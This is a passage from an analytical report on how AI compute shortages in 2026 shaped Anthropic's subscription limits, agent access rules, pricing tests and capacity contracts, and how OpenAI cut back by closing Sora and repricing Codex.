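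Lydia Hallie replied that subscribers would not pay extra: "It's the same subscription, same price per month." People who only typed to Claude or worked with Claude Code directly gained slightly, because they kept their limits and also received a credit. The change greatly reduced the usage included for subscribers who had been using most of their allowance on automated work.

The new system never took effect. Anthropic paused it on 15 June, and automated use continued to count towards the ordinary limits, according to the company's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026). On 7 October, Anthropic introduced monthly API credits for Max, Ultra and Team subscribers without removing any existing benefits. The credits work only with an API key, and Pro subscribers don't get them.

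In the summer, Anthropic still treated tools differently if they signed in to Claude directly instead of going through Claude Code. Junaid (2026), in *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps*, connected a Claude subscription to a rival coding agent called Pi in July and found that Anthropic billed the work by the token as extra usage. Anthropic's current rules, in *Legal and compliance*, bar other companies from putting a Claude login in their own products or sending their users' requests through subscription accounts, but a subscriber may sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code, even one that another company hosts. The advertised limits also assume "ordinary, individual usage", which Anthropic does not define with a number.

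### Claude Code and the Pro plan

On the afternoon of 21 April, Anthropic's pricing page no longer listed Claude Code as part of the $20 Pro plan. Zitron (2026), a technology writer, noticed that Anthropic had also removed Pro from its support pages, which now explained how to use Claude Code "with your Max plan". Existing Pro subscribers could still use Claude Code. As the page listed the plans, a new customer would have had to pay $100 a month for it instead of $20.

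Amol Avasare, Anthropic's head of growth, said on X that this was a test on about 2 per cent of new individual sign-ups. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic manager hints that Pro and Max plans are outgrown*, he argued that Anthropic had designed even the Max plans for chat, before people used Claude Code so heavily. Zitron objected that a test on 2 per cent of new customers didn't explain why every visitor saw the change. Avasare later conceded that changing the public pages had been a mistake and apologised for the confusion.

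Anthropic restored the pricing page before Willison had finished writing about the change, but he still called the episode a "trust bonfire". Willison, who writes tutorials about coding tools, now considered OpenAI's Codex a safer subject to spend time on. A programmer choosing a tool for a team would have had the same worry, since the plan could lose its main feature in an afternoon.

Anthropic probably ran the test to learn how many people would pay $100 for Claude Code if the $20 plan no longer included it. The test can't have been a way to save chips, because removing Claude Code for one new customer in fifty would have had almost no effect on demand. Anthropic's list of plans from late November still includes Claude Code in Pro.

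### Business plans

Companies moved towards paying by usage with much less public argument, partly by returning to an older arrangement. In August 2025, Anthropic sold Claude Code to Team and Enterprise customers only as a pay-as-you-go service, separate from their seats (a seat is one employee's access). It later included Claude Code in premium seats, which AI Price Tracker listed at $150 a month for Team, compared with $25 to $30 for a standard seat.

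In April 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic had changed Enterprise pricing to depend on usage. One analyst thought this could triple the costs of heavy users, according to Nolan. That is plausible, since an employee who gives Claude 50 coding tasks every working day would cost about $470 a month at the Opus prices above, roughly three times the price of a premium Team seat. Few customers would pay exactly that, because Enterprise contracts have their own terms and large customers can negotiate discounts by committing to a certain amount of spending.

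Anthropic's current list of plans is consistent with the report. It marks usage credits, which subscribers buy when they use up their included usage, as not applicable to Enterprise, presumably because those customers already pay for what they use. But the change did not apply to every company at once. The May plan for agent credits included premium Enterprise seats, and the higher weekly limits that Saini reported for September also covered Enterprise, so some Enterprise customers must still have had limits then. Team still has seats and limits.

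Billing by use suits companies better than hobbyists. A company's programmers don't have to stop work when an allowance runs out, and the company pays little for employees who rarely open Claude. But the bill is unpredictable. Anthropic gives Enterprise administrators tools to control spending, so the company decides how to limit its employees' use.

### The dispute over motive

Anthropic attributed the OpenClaw cut-off to both the design of its plans and a lack of capacity. Cherny said that the subscriptions weren't built for such tools. He also called capacity "a resource we manage thoughtfully" and said that Anthropic was giving priority to customers of its own products and its API, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). The Economist, which wrote that the company was "seemingly" trying to curb use, was therefore right, at least in this case.

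The weak point in Anthropic's explanation is that its subscriptions already had limits. A subscriber who used the whole weekly allowance through OpenClaw should have cost Anthropic about as much as one who used it all in Claude Code. This stays roughly true even if a tool caches poorly, as long as uncached text counts in full toward the limit, because the subscriber then reaches the limit sooner. Anthropic has not published how it counted use by outside tools, so the limits may not have matched its costs exactly.

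A better defence is that Anthropic could offer such generous limits only because most people never reached them. When it introduced the weekly limit in 2025, it expected the limit to affect fewer than 5 per cent of subscribers. An agent that works while its owner sleeps can reach the limit every week. If many subscribers run such agents, the company must either lower everyone's limits or exclude the agents. Excluding them protected the limits of the large majority of subscribers, who did not use OpenClaw.

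But the rule depended on which tool subscribers used, not how much they used it. Someone who ran OpenClaw for ten minutes a day lost access, even though subscribers could still keep Claude Code busy all night. This is the best evidence for critics who saw the rule as an attack on competitors. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw and had joined OpenAI in February, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers. Junaid complained that the cheap way to use Claude was available only in Anthropic's own programs, which left Anthropic too little reason to improve them.

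Steinberger's new employer gives him a reason to be harsh, but the complaint about competition doesn't depend on him. If ten coding tasks a day fit within a $20 plan in Claude Code and cost $94 through a rival's program, many people will choose Claude Code even if the rival is better. Anthropic benefits from this whether or not it intended to. It probably wasn't trying to destroy OpenClaw, since it let rivals buy Claude at the same API prices as everyone else and apparently let OpenClaw back in through Claude Code within three weeks.

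Nolan reported that users also accused Anthropic of price rises by stealth over several of the changes. A plan that costs the same but covers less is more expensive for people who used what was removed, so "price rise" is fair for OpenClaw's heavy users and would have been fair for new Pro customers. Anthropic announced the OpenClaw decision by post and email and offered refunds, so "stealth" is wrong there, although the notice was short. "Stealth" fits the Pro test much better, because Anthropic explained it only after people had noticed the edited pages.

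Two lawsuits make a related allegation, that customers can't tell what they are buying. The June complaint in *Kahn v Anthropic PBC* (2026) accuses the company of a "bait and switch" over the Max plans and calls its website a "black box" because it gives no meaningful description of how it calculates usage. A second proposed class action, over the promise of "5x or 20x more usage" than Pro, followed on 8 September, according to Engadget's *Anthropic users are taking the company to court over Max subscription terms*. Anthropic's current table of plans is clearer than its old advertising because it gives separate multiples for the session and the week, but it still doesn't give the size of the Pro allowance.

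The May plan suggests that Anthropic restricted agents partly because of its flat prices, not only because of a chip shortage. By then it had found new capacity and ended the peak-hour rule. If a shortage had been the only reason to restrict agents, Anthropic could have relaxed those restrictions too. Instead, it proposed stricter ones that would charge automated work at API prices at all hours. Ben Hylak, a co-founder of the software company Raindrop.ai, still suspected a severe chip shortage, and VentureBeat also thought demand exceeded supply. They may be right, but even a company with plenty of chips would have reason to stop selling $5,000 of tokens for $200. The pause in June suggests that Anthropic then decided angering its keenest customers would do more harm than keeping the discount, or that it had room to wait.

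### Why ration before raising prices

Heim expected AI companies to raise prices eventually, though for now they preferred to limit usage. The plan with 100 subscribers shows why limits can be the better business choice. Ten of the subscribers run agents, and the plan loses $450 a month. Raising the price from $20 to $25 would turn that loss into a $50 profit, but only if everyone stays. If ten light users leave, income falls to $2,250 while costs fall only to $2,400, and the plan loses $150. Heavy users have the least reason to leave because they still get far more than they pay for.

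A limit that cuts the cost of each heavy user from $200 to $150 also produces a profit of $50. The 90 light users notice nothing, but the ten heavy users are unhappy and are likely to be the people who write about Claude in public, which is roughly what happened in the spring of 2026.

Limits are also easier to undo than price increases. Anthropic ended the peak-hour rule with one announcement once it had more chips. If it had raised Pro to $40 in March and returned it to $20 in May, it would have lost customers in between and annoyed those who had paid for a year in advance. A company that expects new capacity within months has good reason to tolerate complaints about limits until then.

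Some forms of rationing are harder to see than a locked account. Heim mentioned that Anthropic had started to make Sonnet, a smaller and cheaper model, the default. Subscribers who never change the setting then use less compute without reaching any limit, but they also get a less capable model.

Evans (2026) called Anthropic's measures "surge pricing" and compared them with mobile data in the late 2000s, when iPhone owners on flat-rate plans overwhelmed AT&T's network. He expected the same result, a range of flat-rate bundles for different kinds of user. Claude's plans in December 2026 look much like that. The monthly prices are still $20, $100 and $200, but the plans now differ in more than how much use they allow. Max and Ultra subscribers have priority over Pro subscribers when traffic is high. They can also use up to half of their weekly limit on Fable, while Pro subscribers must buy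 credits to use it.

Anthropic has thus raised the price of its most expensive model for its lowest-paying customers without changing the price of Pro. The models now differ enough in cost to make this worthwhile. IntuitionLabs (2025), in a price guide updated on 2 December 2026, lists input tokens at $8 per million for Fable 5.2 and $0.10 per million for Haiku 5.5 with prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. At list price, sending text to Fable therefore costs 80 times as much as sending the same text to Haiku, so a flat fee that covered both without distinction would bring back the problem that agents caused in the spring.

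## Why Anthropic ran short and what it bought

Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $14 billion in February 2026 and more than $30 billion in April, according to The Decoder. Anthropic had to order the chips to serve those customers long before it knew how much demand there would be. At a developer conference on 6 May, chief executive Dario Amodei said the company had planned for tenfold growth, but first-quarter revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of 80-fold. Amodei called this growth "just crazy" and "too hard to handle", and said it was why the company had had difficulties with compute, Fortune (2026) reported.

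### How far demand outran the plan

The 80-fold figure fits the revenue reports. Growing 80-fold in a year means roughly tripling every quarter (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81). Tripling $9 billion gives $27 billion at the end of March, a few weeks before Anthropic announced that it had passed $30 billion.

By the end of March, demand was about 1.7 times what Anthropic had planned for. The plan was for tenfold growth in a year, or 1.78-fold in a quarter, while demand was growing at an 80-fold annual pace, or about threefold in a quarter. At those rates, the ratio of demand to plan after t years is 80^t ÷ 10^t, or 8^t. It would be 2.8 after six months and would reach eight only if the pace lasted a whole year.

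The pace didn't last. The table compares Anthropic's revenue with a path that starts at $9 billion a year and rises tenfold in 12 months. The path is an illustration, because Anthropic has not published its plan. The first-quarter revenue comes from *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026), and the later figures come from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

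| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Annual rate | Tenfold path at mid-quarter | Actual ÷ path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $19 billion | $12 billion | 1.6 |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $46 billion | $21 billion | 2.2 |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $68 billion | $38 billion | 1.8 |

Revenue was furthest ahead of the planned path in the second quarter, at a little over twice the planned level. It grew by 47 per cent in the third quarter, equivalent to 4.6-fold growth over a year, which is well below the planned rate. These ratios probably understate the gap in the spring, because revenue excludes free users and requests that Anthropic limited or failed to answer.

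Tenfold growth may also have been the most that Anthropic prepared for, rather than what it expected. VentureBeat quotes Amodei saying the company "tried to plan very well for a world of 10x growth per year". In another extract from the conversation, CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth*, he describes a range from slight growth to tenfold. If Anthropic ordered capacity for the middle of that range, it fell further short than the table suggests.

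Most of Anthropic's revenue came from companies and developers. In the first nine months of 2026, services billed by use brought in 79 per cent of revenue and subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). But in April, Anthropic had blamed its strained service mainly on consumer growth. Some ChatGPT users may have switched to Claude because of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, though Anthropic's statement gave no reason for the growth.

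### The risk of ordering too much

Some of Anthropic's long-term compute contracts are take-or-pay, which means that it owes the money even if the chips sit idle. But most of its customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, as *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out.

Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on compute and earns $2 billion from it, roughly the ratio that Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026. It has to order next year's compute now. If it orders C billion dollars' worth and customers turn out to want D billion dollars' worth, it can sell only the smaller of the two amounts, so its profit before other costs is

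2 × min(C, D) − C.

| Order placed for | Demand grows 4-fold | Demand grows 10-fold | Demand grows 20-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold growth | $4 billion | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| 10-fold growth | −$2 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 20-fold growth | −$12 billion | $0 | $20 billion |

A company that orders enough compute for tenfold growth and gets 20-fold growth still earns $10 billion, though it has to turn away half of its customers, who may be angry and may not come back. If the same company orders enough for 20-fold growth and gets fourfold, it loses $12 billion, six times the previous year's sales, which could bankrupt it. A cautious buyer will therefore accept some risk of running short.

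The company that ordered too little can try to rent the missing compute at short notice, if anyone has chips to rent. If short-term compute costs 1.5 times the normal price, the second $10 billion worth costs $15 billion and brings in $20 billion, which raises profit from $10 billion to $15 billion. At twice the normal price, the extra compute adds no profit, but the company keeps its customers.

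### Whether Anthropic was too cautious

Evans thought Anthropic had invested less in capacity than any other big lab, partly because it lacked a consumer business. A company with a huge chat service has to buy chips to run it, and can reassign some of them when demand for another product jumps. Anthropic had fewer chips to reassign when programmers' agents began using far more tokens.

OpenAI had taken the opposite risk by spending heavily on compute. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, puts its 2025 costs at $34 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. Heim told Scientific American that OpenAI had more money and "simply" more compute, which would give it a lot of power even if it stopped developing good models. Even so, OpenAI also ran short of compute in the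 spring and closed Sora.

Anthropic had good reason to be cautious, given its size a year earlier. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2025 was $787 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), or about $3.1 billion a year. If each dollar of compute supports two dollars of revenue, annual sales of $30 billion require about $15 billion of compute a year. To be ready for April 2026, Anthropic would have had to commit in 2025 to paying nearly five times its annual sales. Ordering enough compute for 80-fold growth from the end of 2025 would have meant assuming annual sales of $720 billion by the end of 2026, roughly the revenue of the world's largest companies.

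A plan that stopped at tenfold annual growth left almost no room for growth to accelerate. Anthropic's revenue rose from $787 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $1,382 million in the third, already a rate of 9.5-fold a year. New agent products such as Claude Code made faster growth possible.

Anthropic could have reduced the risk by paying more for cancellable contracts, as it did in May 2026. It is unknown whether a supplier would have offered such terms in 2025. Based on the published figures, Anthropic's forecast was reasonable but its reserve was too small, which is a less serious fault than the "strategic misstep" described in the OpenAI memo.

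### Research against customers

A lab short of compute can also serve more customers by doing less research. Heim preferred to divide compute into research and serving rather than training and inference, because labs also use a lot of it to test ideas. He gave research's share as 60 per cent, but that figure was not specific to Anthropic.

Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and planned to use 60 for research and 40 for customers. If demand is 1.7 times the plan, serving everyone takes 68 units and leaves 32 for research, about half the planned amount. If demand is 2.2 times the plan, serving everyone takes 88 units and leaves 12 for research. The lab could end its limits on customers for a while, but it would have to stop most of its research.

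Kahn reported that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. These figures are too large to match the quarterly totals in the same filing, so the research figure may include other research costs. Even so, research probably used most of Anthropic's compute.

Anthropic can move work around more easily than many companies. It has spent years on software that assigns tasks to different makes of chip at different cloud companies (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). It was harder to judge how much doing less research would hurt the company later. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slower growth of the third quarter partly to models that compared badly with OpenAI's. If that is right, Anthropic lost more business from having weaker models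 in the summer than it visibly lost from rationing in the spring, and taking compute away from research could have made the summer losses worse.

So Anthropic limited subscribers in March partly to keep chips for research. It had enough chips to serve more people, but not enough to do that and keep developing models at the pace it wanted.

### The contracts

Between April and October 2026 Anthropic signed contracts with several suppliers, on very different terms.

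| Announced or signed | Supplier | Capacity | Price | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Google and Broadcom | 5 gigawatts | Not announced | From 2027 |
| 20 April | Amazon | Up to 5 gigawatts | Over $100 billion in ten years | Nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026 |
| 6 May | SpaceX | Over 0.3 gigawatts at first | $1.25 billion a month | Within a month |
| May to October | SpaceX, all agreements | Not announced | Up to $120.5 billion | Through 2029 |
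| From about 30 September | Partners in Anthropic Direct | Not announced | $125.2 billion in rent over five years | Not announced |

The Amazon agreement extended an existing one. Anthropic was already using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and run Claude. It expected many more in the second quarter and the newer Trainium3 later in the year. Part of the new capacity was to serve customers in Asia and Europe. Amazon also listed tens of millions of cores of Graviton, its general-purpose processor, a type of chip used for tasks such as running login systems.

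In return, Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion later, on top of an earlier $8 billion. The new money could cover up to a quarter of the $100 billion Anthropic had promised to spend with Amazon. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) presented the deal as a sign that Anthropic was ready to spend as heavily as its largest rivals.

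The Economist described Google's $40 billion, announced on 24 April, as an investment, so Anthropic gets money rather than compute and has to find chips to spend it on. Much of that spending goes back to Google. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports from Anthropic's filings that the company had committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud by 2 November, up from $114.5 billion a week earlier.

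Anthropic put the size of its agreement with Google and Broadcom, which helps Google design its AI chips, at five gigawatts. The investment firm InterCapital gave about 3.5 gigawatts for the chips that Broadcom will supply from 2027 to 2031. The two figures may cover different parts of the agreement. None of this capacity could help in 2026.

Only SpaceX could deliver quickly, because its data centre already had its building, power supply and chips in place. On 6 May Anthropic took over all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Elon Musk, who owns SpaceX, had called Anthropic "misanthropic and evil" earlier in the year. According to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, he said that SpaceX's own AI business had already moved its training to a newer site, Colossus 2, and could spare the old one. The deal didn't increase the world's supply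 of chips, since it only transferred existing ones between AI companies.

According to InterCapital's summary of SpaceX's prospectus, Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or up to $45 billion in all, for access to both Colossus sites, and either company can leave with 90 days' notice. Further agreements followed. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month under two contracts at full delivery. If the first price still applies, the second contract must cost about $1.85 billion a month.

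Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic, own shares in it, buy its models and compete with it. Forlini reported that Anthropic warned investors these companies might put their own computing needs first. Anthropic's response is a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land and power and manage the data centres while Anthropic leases the computing equipment. Anthropic expects the programme to be cheaper in the long run.

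### Money promised and chips running

In May Anthropic listed more than ten gigawatts of capacity under its agreements with Amazon, Google and SpaceX. Only about 1.3 gigawatts of that was due by the end of 2026, with nearly one gigawatt coming from Amazon and the rest from SpaceX. Anthropic also listed $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's cloud and a $50 billion investment in American data centres with Fluidstack, but gave no dates for either.

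The dollar totals are an even poorer measure of the chips in operation. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public, appeared on 26 October with the total of its commitments left blank. Reporters added them up in different ways. Forlini got $542 billion to $567 billion, Kahn up to $750 billion with leases included, and Mowshowitz roughly $800 billion. An amendment of 2 November gave the total as $895.4 billion, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reported a slightly higher figure from a further amendment on 10 November.

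| Part of the $895.4 billion | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 | $69.8 billion | 8% |
| Due by the end of 2030, including those 12 months | $447.5 billion | 50% |
| Due later, nearly all from 2031 to 2045 | About $448 billion | 50% |
| Subject to conditions or rights to terminate, at any date | $213.8 billion | 24% |

Nearly a quarter of the total may never become payable. Some of that quarter depends on whether Anthropic's suppliers can obtain financing, buildings or permits. Cape Fear Advisors noted that Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of the uncertain amount by September 2027. The total also excludes contracts without a fixed price, which Anthropic estimated could cost it another $150 billion to $175 billion.

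### The limits that Anthropic raised

Anthropic immediately passed the new capacity on to users. It announced looser session limits in Claude Code alongside the SpaceX deal on 6 May, and raised the weekly limit a week later. The first increase came before SpaceX had handed over all the chips, so Anthropic must have been confident of getting them within weeks.

It also raised API rate limits "considerably" for Opus, its large model. These limits cap how much a customer can send in a given time, however much the customer is willing to pay. A shortage of chips can explain why Anthropic had kept them low, particularly as it credited the SpaceX deal and its other recent compute deals with allowing the increase. Flat pricing can't explain it, because API customers pay for every token.

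More chips did less for reliability, which improved only gradually.

### What the compute cost

Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter it had an operating loss of $567 million, even though revenue rose by $5.4 billion. In its amended prospectus, Anthropic attributed the loss "primarily" to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts and $2.0 billion of charges for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations. Short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts, according to the prospectus.

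Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from 48 per cent of revenue in the second quarter to 58 per cent in the third, according to Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026). That spending grew 77 per cent, from about $5.5 billion to $9.8 billion, while revenue grew 47 per cent. About half of the third quarter's compute was on short-term contracts. SpaceX probably supplied most of the short-term compute, since the $1.25 billion a month Anthropic pays it comes to $3.75 billion a quarter.

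Nolan named short-term compute as the main cause of the loss and the donation charge as the second, but either was large enough to account for it. Without the donation charge, which involved no cash, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. It would also have broken even if long-term contracts had supplied the same $5.0 billion of compute for 11 or 12 per cent less, and "significantly more" suggests a bigger difference than that. Anthropic has not published the difference, so outsiders cannot calculate how much extra it paid because it had ordered too little.

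About $21.9 billion of the quarter's $23.3 billion net loss is an accounting charge rather than spending on compute. The charge arose mainly because notes that investors can convert into shares became more valuable as Anthropic's value rose.

The short-term compute may still have been a good purchase. Without it, Anthropic would have had roughly half as much compute that summer and would have had to turn away customers, cut research or both. Makhana Mornings called the shortage a problem of scheduling as well as demand, because the customers arrived before the cheaper capacity. Anthropic expects to replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity as Anthropic Direct comes into service.

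Anthropic could lose the SpaceX capacity before its replacement arrives. Either company can give notice on the first SpaceX contract from January 2027 and on the second from March, so Anthropic could lose all of this capacity by the end of May 2027. Most of the conditional capacity in its plans arrives after September of that year. If SpaceX ended the contracts early, Anthropic could be short of compute again for months, even if it had promised to spend heavily in later years.

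Anthropic now also runs the risk it avoided in 2025. Its commitments due in the year after September 2026 total $69.8 billion, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. If sales stopped growing, these payments would take all of its revenue, leaving nothing for salaries or other expenses. Its cash, short-term investments and available credit, which totaled $146.6 billion at the end of September, would cover about two years of payments at that level. At the end of June, its customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases.

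Payments through 2030 average about $105 billion a year. At $1.72 of revenue per dollar of compute, that implies sales of about $180 billion a year, 2.7 times the third-quarter rate. Anthropic would reach this in about eight months if it kept growing 47 per cent a quarter. Williams thought Anthropic could easily pay if growth stayed exponential, but considered the third-quarter slowdown the largest open question about its finances. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again and concluded Anthropic would need more compute than it had ordered.

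## How OpenAI and GitHub cut back

OpenAI and GitHub both cut back in the spring of 2026, even though OpenAI had started the year with far more compute than Anthropic and GitHub belongs to Microsoft, one of the largest owners of data centres. OpenAI closed a product and changed the subscription plans for its coding agent, while GitHub turned new customers away until it could charge by the token.

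### OpenAI's search for compute

OpenAI announced at its developer conference in October 2025 that its API handled 6 billion tokens a minute (OpenAI, 2025). By 31 March 2026, it reported more than 15 billion (OpenAI, 2026). That is about 151 trillion tokens a week, nearly seven times OpenRouter's weekly total in late March.

OpenAI's API traffic grew 2.5-fold in just under six months, while OpenRouter's grew about 3.2-fold in the four months to late March. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, grew much faster than the API as a whole. It had over 2 million weekly users at the end of March, five times as many as three months earlier, and its usage was rising by more than 70 per cent a month.

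Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told the Wall Street Journal that she spent much of her time looking for compute that OpenAI could use soon. According to The Decoder's summary of the interview, OpenAI was making hard choices about which projects to shelve because it lacked the resources for them.

A few weeks later, Fortune's *OpenAI CFO is reportedly at odds with Sam Altman over missed revenue* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Friar feared revenue might not cover the data-centre contracts OpenAI had signed, seemingly the opposite of her earlier worry. The company planned to spend as much as $600 billion on compute by 2030. But ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in February, short of an internal target of 1 billion by the end of 2025, and OpenAI had missed several monthly revenue targets, according to Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI is ‘strongly positioned,’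 says Wedbush’s Dan Ives*.

Friar disputed the reports and described "a vertical wall of demand" in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Sees ‘Vertical Wall of Demand’ for Products* (2026), but she declined to say that OpenAI had hit every target. The two worries are compatible, because a data centre that opens in 2029 can't provide compute for Codex in April 2026.

OpenAI had to buy more expensive compute at the last minute in 2025, which lowered its margins, according to a report by The Information cited in Zitron's *OpenAI CFO Doesn't Believe Company Ready For IPO*. Anthropic did much the same in the summer of 2026, so the "strategic misstep" in OpenAI's memo looks like a mistake that both companies made.

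By July OpenAI had raised its planned compute spending from $600 billion to $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). In September Friar, OpenAI's CFO, said that computing equipment she had bought a year earlier would now sell for three to five times what it cost (赵, *OpenAI CFO：当AI让一切“经验”贬值，什么才是企业的稀缺品？*). She was defending her own purchases, but if the figure is even roughly right, OpenAI gained a lot by ordering early.

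### Why OpenAI closed Sora

OpenAI announced on 24 March that it would close Sora. The app and website ran until 26 April, and OpenAI scheduled the API to close on 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. The Economist, however, wrote that OpenAI shut Sora in March. Users who had bought Sora credits could spend them on Codex.

Video and coding compete for the same chips because OpenAI trains its models, and runs most of them, on Nvidia GPUs, but they use those chips differently. A language model writes one token at a time, each depending on the earlier ones. Sora is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and turns it into a picture over many passes. Its developer Bill Peebles explained this difference in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*.

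A video model has to process the whole clip in every pass. A ten-second clip at 24 frames a second has 240 frames, which the model must keep consistent with one another, so generating one takes far more processing than generating a written answer. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that each clip took minutes to produce. App users could make about five ten-second videos a day for free.

The two also compete for training resources. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman called Sora "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT models and said that pursuing both was very hard. A better GPT model improves ChatGPT, Codex and the API together, while a better Sora model would have helped mostly Sora itself.

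OpenAI gave compute as one of its reasons. Its statement, which CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app* quoted, began its explanation with the words "As we focus and compute demand grows". But Sora was also failing as a product:

- It was losing about $1 million a day. The number of daily users had peaked at about a million and then fallen by more than half.
- The app dropped from first place on the App Store's free chart in October to 126th, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI to discontinue Sora app as Disney exits partnership*.
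- OpenAI faced copyright problems, and some staff feared that cheap, low-quality videos would damage its brand, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*.
- Sora 2 Pro ranked only 19th on a leaderboard of video models.

A loss of $1 million a day across half a million daily users is $2 per user per day, or $60 a month. That is three times the price of ChatGPT Plus, the subscription that gave many users access. OpenAI would have had good reason to close such a product even if chips had been plentiful.

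Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a more flattering explanation, saying that OpenAI didn't want to add the addictive features that would have made Sora profitable (Çelebi, 2026, *Altman reveals why Sora is coming to an end*). He may be sincere, but his explanation implies that Sora wasn't profitable without them.

The timing is better evidence that compute mattered. Downloads had already fallen 45 per cent by January, yet OpenAI kept investing in Sora for two more months. According to TechInformed, it added longer clips and sharper video to the API on 12 March and an editor to the app on 19 March. It announced the closure five days later.

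The obvious new use for OpenAI's chips was Spud, the code name of its next family of models. OpenAI had just finished Spud's initial development, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), and had reportedly moved Sora's chips to running it before telling the public. OpenAI probably chose to cut Sora because of its poor results, and probably did so when it did because Spud needed the chips.

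OpenAI's closure of Sora shows that the company had a better use for the chips, which could be true of a lab with any number of them, even without a worldwide shortage. In TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*, Altman compared the decision with the time of GPT-3, when OpenAI dropped robotics and other projects that were working well so that it could concentrate its compute and researchers.

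The number of chips Sora freed is not public, but its loss of $1 million a day allows a rough estimate. The Decoder put the rent of one of Nvidia's newest GPUs at $4.08 an hour in April. At that price, $1 million a day rents about 10,000 of them. OpenAI probably paid less per chip, which would raise the estimate, while staff and other costs would lower it. For comparison, Anthropic took over more than 220,000 GPUs from SpaceX in May.

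The loss was about $365 million a year, roughly 1 per cent of OpenAI's total costs in 2025. Closing Sora therefore added little to OpenAI's overall supply of computing power, though it freed chips already running and avoided the cost of training more video models. OpenAI also gave up a planned $1 billion investment from Disney, which had agreed to license more than 200 characters for use in Sora, though neither company had paid the other anything.

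### New prices and limits for Codex

OpenAI changed the terms of Codex twice in April. From 2 April, companies on its Business and Enterprise plans could add Codex-only users and pay for the tokens they used, with no fixed fee or rate limits. OpenAI's *Codex now offers pay-as-you-go pricing for teams* (2026) also announced a price cut for an ordinary Business seat, which includes some Codex use, from $25 to $20 a month on annual billing.

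OpenAI announced token billing as an addition to flat pricing, and a company could keep its ordinary seats and their limits, though The Decoder described the change as a move from flat pricing to token billing. OpenAI also tried to encourage use with a $100 credit for each new Codex-only user, up to $500 per team. It stopped selling the pay-as-you-go seats to Business customers on 24 June, but those who already had them kept them.

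On 9 April OpenAI introduced a $100 monthly plan for individuals, priced between its $20 Plus and $200 Pro plans. It also "rebalanced" Plus to allow more sessions over the week and fewer long sessions in one day. The table gives the limits VentureBeat reported for tasks run on the user's own machine with GPT-5.4, OpenAI's main model at the time.

| Plan | Messages per five hours | Minimum messages per dollar of monthly price |
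|---|---|---|
| $20 Plus | 20 to 100 | 1 |
| $100 Pro, until 31 May | 200 to 1,000 | 2 |
| $100 Pro, after 31 May | 100 to 500 | 1 |
| $200 Pro | 400 to 2,000 | 2 |

A temporary offer doubled the new plan's allowance until 31 May, so the figures after that date are half the launch figures. From June, a subscriber who moved from Plus to the $100 plan therefore paid five times as much for five times the allowance.

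The change to Plus most affected programmers who liked to work in one long burst, and OpenAI aimed the new $100 plan at them. Spreading use more evenly over the week makes it less likely that many heavy sessions coincide. But unlike Anthropic's rule, the change did not move work away from busy hours, so OpenAI may have made it as much to sell the $100 plan as to reduce the load on its chips.

OpenAI gave Codex users more usage in the same week. On 8 April it reset the limits on every plan to celebrate 3 million weekly users, according to The Next Web (2026). The next day it reset the limits of $200 subscribers again and extended their doubled usage to 31 May, as The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI introduces a new $100/month Pro tier* reported. VentureBeat saw this as an attempt to win over the OpenClaw users whom Anthropic had just cut off. OpenAI evidently had enough compute to grow Codex after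 taking some from a product it didn't want to grow.

### GitHub's limits and its halt on new subscribers

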